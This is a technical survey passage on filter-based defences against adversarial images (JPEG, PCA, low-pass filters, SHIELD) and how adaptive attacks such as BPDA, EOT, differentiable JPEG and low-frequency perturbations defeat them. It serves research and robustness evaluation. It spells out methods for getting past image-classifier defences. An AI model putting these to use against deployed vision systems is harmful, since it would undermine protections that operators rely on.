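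None of these attackers knew about the recovery step. Bafna and colleagues discussed an attacker who reverse-engineers the algorithm, but they thought it unclear how anyone would do so, because they took the defence to be non-differentiable. They also proposed random starting estimates as a further obstacle. This looks weak, since an algorithm that converges to a good answer from any starting point will also lose much of the randomness along the way. They claimed a successful defence against "worst-case" L0 adversaries in the conference abstract, but against "well known" L0 adversaries in the abstract of the full version.

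*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a test of the defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. Every operation in the recovery algorithm was already differentiable, so the attacker only had to reimplement it in a library that computes gradients and place it in front of the classifier as an extra layer. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, otherwise unmodified, then fooled the combined system by changing a median of 14.8 pixels. The median for an undefended network is 15, so the defence added no measurable robustness. The paper also describes the original claim as implausible, because Bafna and colleagues reported over 75 per cent accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although earlier research had shown that changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit.

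The attack does not contradict the theorem, because the proof covers only corruptions much smaller than those that fool the network. With 40 coefficients and 14.8 corrupted pixels, $kt$ is 592, while the explicit condition for 784 pixels requires $kt$ to be below 29 even in the most favourable case.

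## How the filters perform when the attacker does not know of them

An attacker who does not know about a filter computes the perturbation for the classifier alone. That computation does not favour the patterns the filter keeps, so the filter has a good chance of removing much of the perturbation. The filter must also leave enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise. The experiments that made filters look promising, most of them from 2016 to 2018, tested filters against this kind of attacker.

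### Six filters on the same 1,000 images

Shaham and colleagues took 1,000 images and a trained Inception-v3 network from the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They attacked the network with FGSM, I-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, filtered the attacked images and passed them back to the same network. For FGSM and I-FGSM, the step size ranged from about 1 to 23 on the 0–255 scale. They did not retrain the network on filtered images, so any accuracy lost to the filter's distortion counted against the defence.

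Each filter's settings were tuned against an attacker who had the network's weights but did not know of the filter, and the results reported are against that same attacker. No separate images are mentioned for the tuning, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the filters work.

Every filter lowered the network's accuracy on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for this network and for Inception-v4, a second network used for transfer attacks.

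| Filter | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Soft-thresholding | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Wavelet approximation, one level | 90.1 | 93.3 |
| JPEG, quality 23 | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| Fourier low-pass | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| PCA, per image | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| PCA, patchwise | 73.0 | 81.1 |

With 1,000 images, one percentage point is ten images, so the two wavelet methods perform almost equally. PCA reduces accuracy on unattacked images much more. With the patchwise version, Inception-v3 misclassified 27 per cent of them, compared with 4.4 per cent without a filter.

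Which filter gave the best defence depended on the attack, the size of the perturbation and whether the attacker had the target's weights. For the transfer attacks, Shaham and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested the filtered images on Inception-v4.

| Attack | Attacker has the target's weights | Transfer attack, relative L2 length above about 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | JPEG, but soft-thresholding and patchwise PCA for large perturbations | JPEG |
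| I-FGSM | JPEG, for the most part | JPEG, with soft-thresholding also effective |
| Carlini–Wagner | JPEG, for the most part | Soft-thresholding; JPEG did poorly |

Patchwise PCA keeps only 13 of 169 components, which removes much of both the image and the perturbation. This probably explains why it did well against large FGSM perturbations but badly on clean images. The trade-off would be worthwhile only if a defender expected large perturbations most of the time.

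Transferred perturbations with a relative length below 0.08 hardly reduced Inception-v4's accuracy, and none of the filters helped against them. Filtering itself lowers accuracy by a few points, so it cannot give a net gain when the attack does little damage. Shaham and colleagues did not test much larger perturbations because these were becoming noticeable. The low-pass filter and both forms of PCA did not do well against any transfer attack.

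Soft-thresholding worked better than JPEG on transferred Carlini–Wagner images. This contradicts the claim in Shaham and colleagues' introduction that JPEG does as well as or better than the other filters across all attacks, whether or not the attacker has the weights. Soft-thresholding also reduced accuracy on clean images less than JPEG did, but JPEG was the best general choice against an attacker with the weights.

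### JPEG in front of an unchanged classifier

The idea of using JPEG as a defence came from the observation that most photographs in ImageNet were JPEG files before anyone trained a network on them. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that an adversarial perturbation probably moves a picture out of the set of JPEG images, and that compressing the picture again might bring it back. They called this set the "JPG subspace", although it is not strictly a subspace, because rounded coefficients form a grid of separate points.

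They tested the idea on OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, without retraining it. They attacked the ImageNet validation images with FGSM and compressed the resulting images at quality 75. The network's accuracy on clean images was 58 per cent.

| FGSM budget | Attacked | Attacked, then compressed | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
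| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG compression repaired most of the damage from the smallest perturbations but little from the largest, even though the largest were still barely visible to an untrained eye. Dziugaite and colleagues called compression "far from a solution".

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They took the change that JPEG made to each attacked picture, randomly shuffled its values among the positions and added the result to the attacked picture. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell from 23 to 7 per cent. The benefit of JPEG therefore depends on the structure of its changes, not just their size. The researchers said they did not know why compression reverses small perturbations.

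In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50 network. They tried plain JPEG at nine quality levels, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood), and their own SHIELD defence, which adds retrained networks and random compression. Their attacks included DeepFool, which searches for the nearest class border by repeatedly treating the border as flat, and FGSM and I-FGSM, both with a budget of 4/255.

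| Defence | Clean | Carlini–Wagner L2 | DeepFool | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 53.5 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |
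| Relative L2 length | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0533 | 0.0597 |

The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks in the table are a very easy test, because each perturbation's norm was at most about a quarter of 1 per cent of its image's and the perturbations stopped just past the decision boundary. Against both attacks, every defence in the table restored accuracy to within a percentage point of what it achieved on clean images. The abstract claims that the defences eliminate up to 98 per cent of attacks by an adversary who has the model's weights. That figure comes from plain JPEG at quality 100 against DeepFool.

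Unlike Shaham and colleagues, Das and colleagues chose not to enlarge the finished perturbations, because an enlarged perturbation is no longer the one the attack optimised. They also ruled out searching with a larger margin because it would take too much computing time.

The results for FGSM and I-FGSM are more informative. Reducing the JPEG quality from 100 to 20 raised accuracy under FGSM by 12 points but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 7 points. A defender who uses plain JPEG has to trade accuracy on attacked pictures against accuracy on clean ones, and the right balance depends on how often attacks happen.

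Compression does not have to use the cosine transform. JPEG2000 is a later standard that applies wavelets to the whole picture, so it avoids the visible borders between 8 × 8 blocks. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared the two on 1,000 ImageNet images with an Inception-v3 network that they did not retrain. When they compressed as hard as their software allowed, JPEG2000 was clearly ahead:

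| Attack | No compression | JPEG | JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5/255 | 22.1% | 47.5% | 63.4% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 24.4% | 40.0% | 52.3% |
| FGSM, 20/255 | 26.6% | 37.8% | 42.8% |
| I-FGSM, 15/255 | 1.6% | 22.9% | 51.1% |

However, the JPEG2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5, so the difference may only mean that JPEG2000 removed more. Aydemir and colleagues also compared the formats at equal distortion, using four levels of distortion and four attacks. JPEG2000 did better in nine of these sixteen comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie. This is much weaker support for their conclusion that JPEG2000 is the better defence. They do not report accuracy on compressed clean images, so it is unknown how much such heavy compression reduces it.

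### Retraining the classifier on compressed images

A network that has only seen sharp photographs makes mistakes on heavily compressed ones. Training it on compressed images reduces these mistakes and allows stronger compression. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, called this "vaccinating" the network. They retrained a small network nine times, at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20. Each network classified the incoming picture at all nine qualities, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset.

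| Images | Original network | 81 votes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.02 | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, clean | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM, 0.08 | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

Clean accuracy did not drop. But the attacker in this test had the weights of the original network, whose output was not counted in the vote. The perturbations therefore had to survive the compression and also transfer to nine retrained networks.

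SHIELD applies the same idea with less computation. Its four networks, retrained at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, each have one vote. It also draws one of the four qualities at random for every 8 × 8 block, so that an attacker cannot predict the exact rounding. Against FGSM at 4/255, the four votes gave 59.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.1 per cent for a scheme with 64 votes. Compression was also favoured for its speed. On an ordinary desktop computer, plain JPEG processed 50,000 images in under two minutes, at least 22 times as fast as total variation denoising, a common smoothing method.

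SHIELD beat every plain JPEG setting against FGSM and I-FGSM, but the comparison favours it. The attacker had an exact copy of the network used with plain JPEG, but only an earlier version of the four networks used in SHIELD. These experiments also cannot show whether SHIELD's randomly chosen compression qualities help, because an attacker who does not know about the compression does not try to predict it. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), a team that included SHIELD's designers, later gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, and only 17 of 1,000 attacked images kept their correct label.

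Das and colleagues also computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on two other networks defended by JPEG compression. Inception-v4 classified 71.0 per cent of the FGSM images correctly, compared with a clean accuracy of 80.2 per cent. They did not report its accuracy on the same images without JPEG. Perturbations often transfer poorly between networks, so much of this accuracy may not come from the compression.

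Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, came closest to separating the effect of a filter from the effect of retraining. They tested JPEG at quality 75 on ImageNet next to four other transforms:

- cropping and rescaling, averaged over 30 random crops;
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits;
- total variation minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs a smooth picture from them;
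- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs.

They first filtered attacked images before passing them to an ordinary ResNet-50 whose weights the attacker had. Cropping worked best, with 40 to 60 per cent of images classified correctly, compared with 76 per cent for clean images. They then retrained the network for each transform except cropping, which was already part of its normal training, and reused the old perturbations. Accuracy rose sharply for all of these transforms, including JPEG.

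Finally, they gave the attacker the retrained networks, but still no knowledge of the transforms. JPEG and the 3-bit reduction now proved weak. Even with quilting, accuracy against perturbations of relative length 0.06 fell by about half, from 64–66 per cent when the attacker used the old network to 31–40 per cent when the attacker had the new one. Quilting's accuracy on clean images was about 70 per cent in both tests.

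Much of the benefit of retraining thus came from the attacker having an outdated copy of the network. The same may be true of SHIELD and the 81-vote scheme, because their original tests never gave the attacker the retrained weights. Guo and colleagues drew a different lesson and recommended transforms that are random and hard to differentiate, because an attacker could not easily include them when computing an attack.

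### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Supporters of filters usually say the filters work because adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies, which JPEG and low-pass filters remove. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) supports this view, reporting that attackers concentrate on the high-frequency components of images whether or not they have the network's weights. It also argues that ordinary networks are fragile because they rely on these components, while robust networks rely on low frequencies.

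Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, computed PGD perturbations for a whole test set and averaged their Fourier spectra. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. They were high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, which are concentrated at low frequencies.

A low-pass filter can help even when a perturbation is spread evenly across frequencies. The filter that Shaham and colleagues used keeps about 15 per cent of the Fourier coefficients. It would remove about 85 per cent of the squared length of such a perturbation, or 61 per cent of its L2 length, and the photograph would lose far less. However, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks still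 reduced accuracy significantly after a low-pass filter had removed their high frequencies, or a high-pass filter their low ones.

The perturbation's spectrum also depends on how the network was trained. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for an adversarially trained network shift to low frequencies and resemble natural images. A low-pass filter in front of such a network would remove little of the perturbation without also removing parts of the image.

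The choice of dataset also matters. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which cosine frequencies of a perturbation most affect a network's output under PGD.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | high frequencies | shift towards low |
| TinyImageNet | low to middle | more concentrated there |
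| ImageNet | low to middle | more concentrated there |

The pattern stayed the same with a different network architecture, smaller ImageNet pictures or an L2 budget. Another experiment suggests a reason. Training networks while randomly deleting 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. The ImageNet network depended heavily on low frequencies even without adversarial training, so attacks on it could be expected to target them.

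Maiya and colleagues conclude that the early success of blurring and JPEG misled researchers, who took it as proof of the explanation for why the filters worked. They add that nobody can run the opposite test fairly, because deleting low frequencies also deletes what identifies the object. Their criticism of the reasoning is sound, but their claim that most of the early experiments used only CIFAR-10 does not fit the JPEG studies. Dziugaite and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and the SHIELD team all used ImageNet, and JPEG helped there too, at least while the attacker was unaware of it.

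Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than removing high-frequency perturbations. In the SHIELD experiments, JPEG at quality 100 raised accuracy under I-FGSM from 7.5 to 52.5 per cent, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. At that quality the rounding is so fine that the brightness channel keeps nearly all its detail. Das and colleagues saw the same effect in 2017, when quality 100 brought the steepest drop in DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10. JPEG lowers the resolution of the colour channels at every quality setting, so they suggested that DeepFool mainly alters colour, but they did not test this.

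Another possible explanation is that some perturbations fit one network too closely. Without a defence, I-FGSM did more damage than FGSM in the SHIELD tests. The order reversed after compression at quality 100, with 52.5 per cent accuracy under I-FGSM and 44.0 per cent under FGSM. The same reversal appeared in Wang and colleagues' 2026 transfer tests, where I-FGSM did more damage than FGSM on ResNet-50 but less on Inception-v3. A perturbation fitted to one network over many small steps may fail after any structured change to the picture, whatever its frequencies.

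Low frequencies are not safe in any case. Yin and colleagues added single Fourier waves to ImageNet pictures and mapped the errors of an ordinarily trained network. The network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves, and the most damaging ones reduced its accuracy to below 30 per cent. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises such experiments as showing that ordinary networks are sensitive to all frequencies except low ones. This needs qualifying for ImageNet, because the published map covers only waves with up to 31 cycles across the picture. Shaham and colleagues' low-pass filter keeps waves of up to 65 cycles, so it would let through every wave on the map. These waves were much stronger than the usual budget of 4/255 allows, but Yin and colleagues found them without using gradients.

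Retraining behind a low-pass filter also makes a network more dependent on the low frequencies that remain. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and tested it on natural disturbances. Accuracy rose from 72.7 to 89.3 per cent on blurred pictures, but it fell from 82.3 to 69.2 per cent on pictures with altered contrast and from 90.0 to 81.9 per cent on pictures with artificial fog. Contrast changes and fog mainly affect low frequencies. The researchers expected an attacker who searched the low frequencies to find errors easily, so they warned against relying on JPEG or any other method that only removes high frequencies.

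### A learned filter from 2025

More recent work replaces the fixed choice of patterns with a learned one. In *Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of layers in order of strength, each a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. This decomposition is closely related to the per-image PCA that Shaham and colleagues tested. The new module stacks the layers as additional channels rather than simply dropping the weak ones. It then builds features from them at several levels and adjusts the weight of each feature according to the others, to suppress those that contribute most to an attack. Defenders can attach the module to existing image classifiers.

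Liu and colleagues designed and tested the module against several types of transfer attack, and claim state-of-the-art robustness in that setting. The claim does not cover an attacker who has the weights or knows about the module. Such an attacker could probably compute gradients through it, because the singular value decomposition is differentiable as long as no two singular values are equal.

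## How attackers get past a filter they know

An attacker who knows the filter treats it as the first layer of the network and attacks the combined model. With a linear filter, this takes little more than the chain rule. JPEG is harder because its rounding step has no useful derivative, and random transforms make the gradient noisy. Attackers have had standard methods for handling both problems since 2018.

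### The gradient through a projection

Write $L(x,y)$ for the loss of the classifier alone and $P = VV^{T}$ for a filter that projects onto the retained subspace. The defended system then has the loss $F(x) = L(Px, y)$. Because $P$ is symmetric, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla F(x) = P^{T}g = Pg, \qquad g = \nabla_u L(u,y)\ \text{ at }\ u = Px.$$

The attacker filters the picture, computes the classifier's ordinary gradient $g$ at the result, and filters $g$ too. The filtered gradient $Pg$ is a sum of the patterns that the filter keeps. Filtering removes only the directions in which a change to the picture would not reach the classifier.

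If an attacker with an L2 budget takes every step along $Pg$, each step lies in the retained subspace. The whole perturbation $\delta$ lies there too, apart from small corrections that keep pixel values in range. Ignoring these corrections, $P\delta = \delta$, so the filter removes nothing. In the four-pixel example, the attacker gets perturbations like (2, 2, −2, −2) without studying the filter.

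The filter does force the attacker to use a longer perturbation, because the loss at first rises by $\|Pg\|_2$ per unit of L2 length instead of $\|g\|_2$. If $g$ were spread evenly over all directions and the filter kept 15 per cent of them, the ratio of these rates would be $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$, and the attacker would need a perturbation about 2.6 times as long for the same first-order effect. This is usually not a serious obstacle, since perturbations as short as the Carlini–Wagner ones in the SHIELD tests can be made several times longer and still be hard to see.

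Attacks on other filters need only small adjustments. For a linear filter $A$ that is not a projection, such as a wavelet approximation enlarged by interpolation, the gradient is $A^{T}g$ with $g$ computed at $Ax$, which standard software computes automatically. An attacker can also differentiate through soft-thresholding, which has slope 1 for coefficients above the threshold and 0 for those below it, but the gradient doesn't show that pushing a small coefficient past the threshold might help. If the defence computes PCA separately for each image, the components change with the image, so the attacker recomputes them at every step.

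The same reasoning applies to detectors that use principal components to spot attacked images rather than repair them. A detector that checks for unusual coefficients on the weaker components finds nothing if the perturbation lies entirely in the stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper as one of the sources for its count of more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that failed under later analysis.

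### The Filtered Gradient Attack

Shaham and colleagues devised their own attack on filters, the Filtered Gradient Attack (FGA). They divide the basis into retained patterns $D_r$ and filtered patterns $D_f$ and write the image as

$$x = D_r z_r + D_f z_f.$$

The attacker may change only the retained coefficients $z_r$. The gradient with respect to them is $D_r^{T}\nabla_x L(x,y)$, and translating it back into pixels gives

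$$D_r D_r^{T}\,\nabla_x L(x,y) = P\,\nabla_x L(x,y).$$

The gradient FGA uses is almost the exact gradient of the defended system. FGA computes the classifier's gradient at the original picture $x$, whereas the exact gradient uses the filtered picture $Px$, which is what the classifier receives. The two agree if the classifier is linear or the filter leaves the clean picture unchanged, but they can differ a good deal for a heavy filter such as patchwise PCA.

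The attack that Shaham and colleagues ran also ends with a sign, as FGSM does:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(P\,\nabla_x L(x,y))\big).$$

Taking the sign can move the perturbation out of the retained subspace again. For example, it turns a slow sine wave into a square wave. About 81 per cent of the square wave's squared length is in a sine wave at the original frequency. The rest is in sine waves at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of that frequency, which a low-pass filter may remove. A one-level Haar approximation is an exception because its retained images are constant on each 2 × 2 block. Their signs are therefore constant on each block too, and the perturbation stays in the subspace.

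A simple bound limits how much the sign can waste. Let $h = P\nabla_x L$, with $d$ values. Since $\langle \mathrm{sgn}(h), h\rangle = \|h\|_1$, the part of $\mathrm{sgn}(h)$ that lies in the retained subspace has a squared length of at least

$$\frac{\|h\|_1^2}{\|h\|_2^2}.$$

If the values of $h$ follow a bell curve, this comes to $2/\pi$, or about 64 per cent, of the total $d$. The filter can then remove at most 36 per cent.

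Under an L∞ budget, the attacker loses nothing when the filter discards part of the perturbation. The first-order change in the loss is $\langle h, \delta\rangle$, and among all perturbations with no value larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(h)$ makes it largest. But Shaham and colleagues plotted accuracy against the relative L2 length of the perturbation, and the discarded part adds to that length without raising the loss. An attacker with an L2 budget would move along $h$ itself, which raises the loss about 25 per cent faster for the same length when the values of $h$ follow a bell curve.

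A more serious weakness is that Shaham and colleagues filtered the gradient with whichever defence they were attacking, including nonlinear ones such as JPEG and soft-thresholding. The chain rule justifies this for a projection, but not for JPEG or soft-thresholding. The true derivative of soft-thresholding keeps the coefficients that are large in the *image*, while FGA keeps those large in the *gradient*. JPEG's rounding constants suit pixel values from 0 to 255, so there is no reason to expect a gradient compressed with them to point in a useful direction.

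### BPDA for steps without a useful derivative

JPEG replaces a coefficient $c$ with $q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$. This function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates through real JPEG compression therefore gets a zero gradient, which doesn't show how to change the image. The defence then appears strong in a test even if many small perturbations would defeat it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this kind of obstacle an obfuscated gradient in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

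Their remedy was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real transform $t$ forwards and uses a differentiable stand-in $s$ only when computing the gradient. With $J_s$ for the matrix of the stand-in's derivatives,

$$\nabla F(x) \approx J_s(x)^{T}\, \nabla_u L(u,y)\ \text{ at }\ u = t(x).$$

The simplest stand-in is the identity, $s(x) = x$. Its matrix of derivatives is the identity matrix, so the attacker compresses the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed version, and applies it to the uncompressed one. This makes sense because a compressed picture looks much like the original. In the earlier rounding example, the first small increases to the coefficient of 44 have no effect. If the gradient shows that a larger value would raise the loss, the attacker keeps increasing the coefficient until it crosses the rounding border and the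 value passed to the classifier changes by 10.

The attacker must keep the real transform in the forward pass. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) reports that Athalye and colleagues found attacks much less effective or completely ineffective when the transform was replaced in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. An attacker who replaces it in both is optimising against an image that the classifier never receives.

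Shaham and colleagues used BPDA with the identity against all their filters, including the linear ones, which did not need it. For a linear projection, the two attacks in their study each get half of the exact calculation right:

| Attack | Picture at which the attacker computes the gradient | What the attacker does with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | filtered | filters it |
| FGA | original | filters it |
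| BPDA with the identity | filtered | uses it unchanged |

The identity is a crude choice for the low-pass filter. It leaves in the gradient every direction that the filter will remove.

Rusu and colleagues see the success of the identity as a basic weakness of filters that clean up images. The weakness is hard to avoid because the filter must change images only slightly if the classifier is to recognise them without retraining. The smaller the change, the better the identity works as a stand-in for the filter.

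### Differentiable JPEG

An attacker can also build a more faithful stand-in for JPEG. The colour conversion, the reduced colour resolution and the cosine transform are all linear, so their exact gradients are available. Only the rounding needs replacing. One smooth substitute is

$$\rho(u) = \mathrm{round}(u) + \big(u - \mathrm{round}(u)\big)^3, \qquad \rho'(u) = 3\big(u - \mathrm{round}(u)\big)^2,$$

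where $u = c/q$ is the coefficient after division. It stays close to the true rounded value, but it has a slope that depends on how near the coefficient is to a rounding border. With a constant of 10:

| Coefficient | Real JPEG | Smooth version | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| 47 | 50 | 49.73 | 0.27 |
| 44 | 40 | 40.64 | 0.48 |
| 42 | 40 | 40.08 | 0.12 |

The largest slope, 0.75, is at a border. An attacker who uses this version therefore gives more weight to coefficients like 44, which a small change can move to the next multiple of 10. With the identity, every coefficient has the same slope of 1.

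The cubic version has a flaw too, because its slope is zero wherever a coefficient is already an exact multiple of the constant. If the picture has just been through the same compression, nearly all its coefficients are exact multiples, so the attacker needs a random starting point to get a nonzero slope. With either version, the attacker has to check the finished image against real JPEG, because its rounding may remove a perturbation that works on the smooth version.

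### Averaging over random transforms

Some defences draw a new transform for every picture. A gradient computed for one random draw may then point the wrong way for the next. The standard countermeasure is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which aims at the average loss over the random choices:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, L(t(x),y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x),y).$$

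The attacker draws $k$ transforms, computes a gradient for each and takes a step along their average. The random error in this average falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a hundred draws reduce it to a tenth of the error from a single draw but take a hundred times as much computation. If a transform is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA for each draw and EOT for the average. EOT remains part of careful testing, and *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper on removing perturbations with injected noise, says it makes robustness measurements accurate despite random or non-differentiable steps.

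These two techniques undercut the argument that Guo and colleagues made for random, non-differentiable transforms, which they had tested only against attackers unaware of the defence. Their case for image quilting rested on the fact that its output contains only pixels from clean photographs, taken from a database of a million small patches. But the attacker still influences which patches are used, because the defence chooses each one for its similarity to a patch of the attacked picture. Total variation minimisation also returns a picture close to its input, so the identity is a plausible stand-in there too.

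Rusu and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues counted quilting among the defences that mainly obstruct gradients. Rusu and colleagues also report that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, left several input transforms with little or no robustness.

Their list of gradient-obstructing defences also wrongly includes Shaham and colleagues' low-pass filter, which is linear and does not hide the gradient. If an attack fails against this filter, the attacker probably left it out of the gradient calculation.

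### Low-frequency attacks

When the retained patterns are slow waves, FGA becomes a low-frequency attack. The attacker writes the perturbation as $\delta = V_{\text{low}}\,z$, where the columns of $V_{\text{low}}$ are the slow waves, and uses the gradient $V_{\text{low}}^{T}\nabla_x L$ to search for the coefficients $z$. Shaham and colleagues note that the resulting perturbations are smoother than usual. Their test of FGA against the low-pass filter was an attack of this kind, except that it applied the sign function at the end.

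An attacker who uses low frequencies does not need to know the exact filter. A perturbation made of waves with up to 30 cycles across the picture passes unchanged through any filter that keeps those waves, whether the cutoff is 40 cycles or 65. It also has a good chance of surviving JPEG compression. Within each 8 × 8 block, a slow wave looks almost like a uniform change in brightness. A limit on the change to each pixel still allows a large change to this uniform pattern, and common JPEG settings round it more finely than most other patterns.

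Keeping to low frequencies also helps query attackers, because they have fewer directions to search. In a 299 × 299 picture, waves of up to 20 cycles account for about 1.4 per cent of all Fourier coefficients, so an attacker who keeps to these waves and estimates the gradient one direction at a time needs roughly a seventieth of the queries. The classifier may be less sensitive to these waves than to the ones the attacker gives up. For ImageNet networks this drawback seems modest, given how strongly Maiya and colleagues found them to depend on low frequencies.

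### Why JPEG still came out best in 2018

Shaham and colleagues ran FGA and BPDA against all their filters and concluded that JPEG was the most successful defence under both. They present these results only as curves. Their conclusion holds for these attacks, but both were single-step attacks that used FGSM with a modified gradient.

Single-step attacks are especially weak against rounding. The attacker computes the gradient once, moves every pixel by the full amount, and never checks which coefficients have crossed a rounding boundary. An attacker who takes many small steps compresses the image again after each one and can correct the direction. More steps help even without rounding, as Mądry and colleagues showed by comparing FGSM with PGD.

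The ranking also depends on how well each attack suits each filter. FGA has a sound derivation for projections but none for JPEG, which gave JPEG an advantage unrelated to its robustness. BPDA treats JPEG as the identity when computing gradients, which ignores the reduced colour resolution and the rounding. Single-step attacks can show which filter most hinders a quick attack, but stronger attacks were needed to measure how much accuracy survives a determined attacker.

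### PCA and JPEG under stronger attacks

Rusu and colleagues did so in 2022, when they tested two PCA filters and two JPEG settings on CIFAR-10 alongside keyed transforms. They used the usual budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, and four kinds of attack:

- PGD with 100 steps and 10 random restarts;
- a multi-targeted version of PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, which they did not run against JPEG;
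- Square, a query attack that searches at random without gradients, with 10,000 evaluations and 10 restarts;
- AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning.

They computed gradients with BPDA for JPEG but did not need it for PCA. The combined figure counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly both without an attack and under every attack tried.

| Accuracy in per cent | Full PCA | Block PCA | JPEG, quality 23 | JPEG, quality 10 |
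|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.10 | 96.39 | 88.15 | 81.17 |
| L∞ 8/255: AutoAttack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.90 | 32.58 |
| L∞ 8/255: PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.49 | 27.48 |
| L∞ 8/255: Square | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.36 | 6.34 |
| L∞ 8/255: combined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 2.26 |
| L2 0.5: AutoAttack | 0.00 | 0.06 | 62.95 | 62.98 |
| L2 0.5: PGD | 0.41 | 0.17 | 60.37 | 60.38 |
| L2 0.5: Square | 12.85 | 11.66 | 28.33 | 21.92 |
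| L2 0.5: combined | 0.02 | 0.00 | 14.94 | 14.56 |

The PCA filters offered negligible protection, as one would expect from the gradient of a projection. With JPEG at quality 23, the setting Shaham and colleagues used, accuracy under the L∞ attacks was 0.61 per cent (61 of the 10,000 test images).

Comparing PGD with Square shows how much JPEG interferes with gradient attacks. PGD is normally the stronger attack because it uses the gradient, and at the L2 budget it left the PCA filters with almost no accuracy, while Square left them with about 12 per cent. Against JPEG, however, PGD left about 60 per cent accuracy and Square, which uses no gradient, left only 22 to 28 per cent. A tester who relied on BPDA alone would have greatly overestimated JPEG's robustness. The identity is evidently a mediocre approximation of heavy compression. A differentiable version of JPEG might work better, though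 Rusu and colleagues did not report one.

The two JPEG settings show a similar pattern at the L∞ budget. Lowering the quality from 23 to 10 seemed to raise robust accuracy from 11.9 to 32.6 per cent under AutoAttack, but raised it by only one percentage point under Square. Most of the apparent gain came from a worse gradient. The stronger compression also lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 points, and it did not raise the combined accuracy at the L2 budget.

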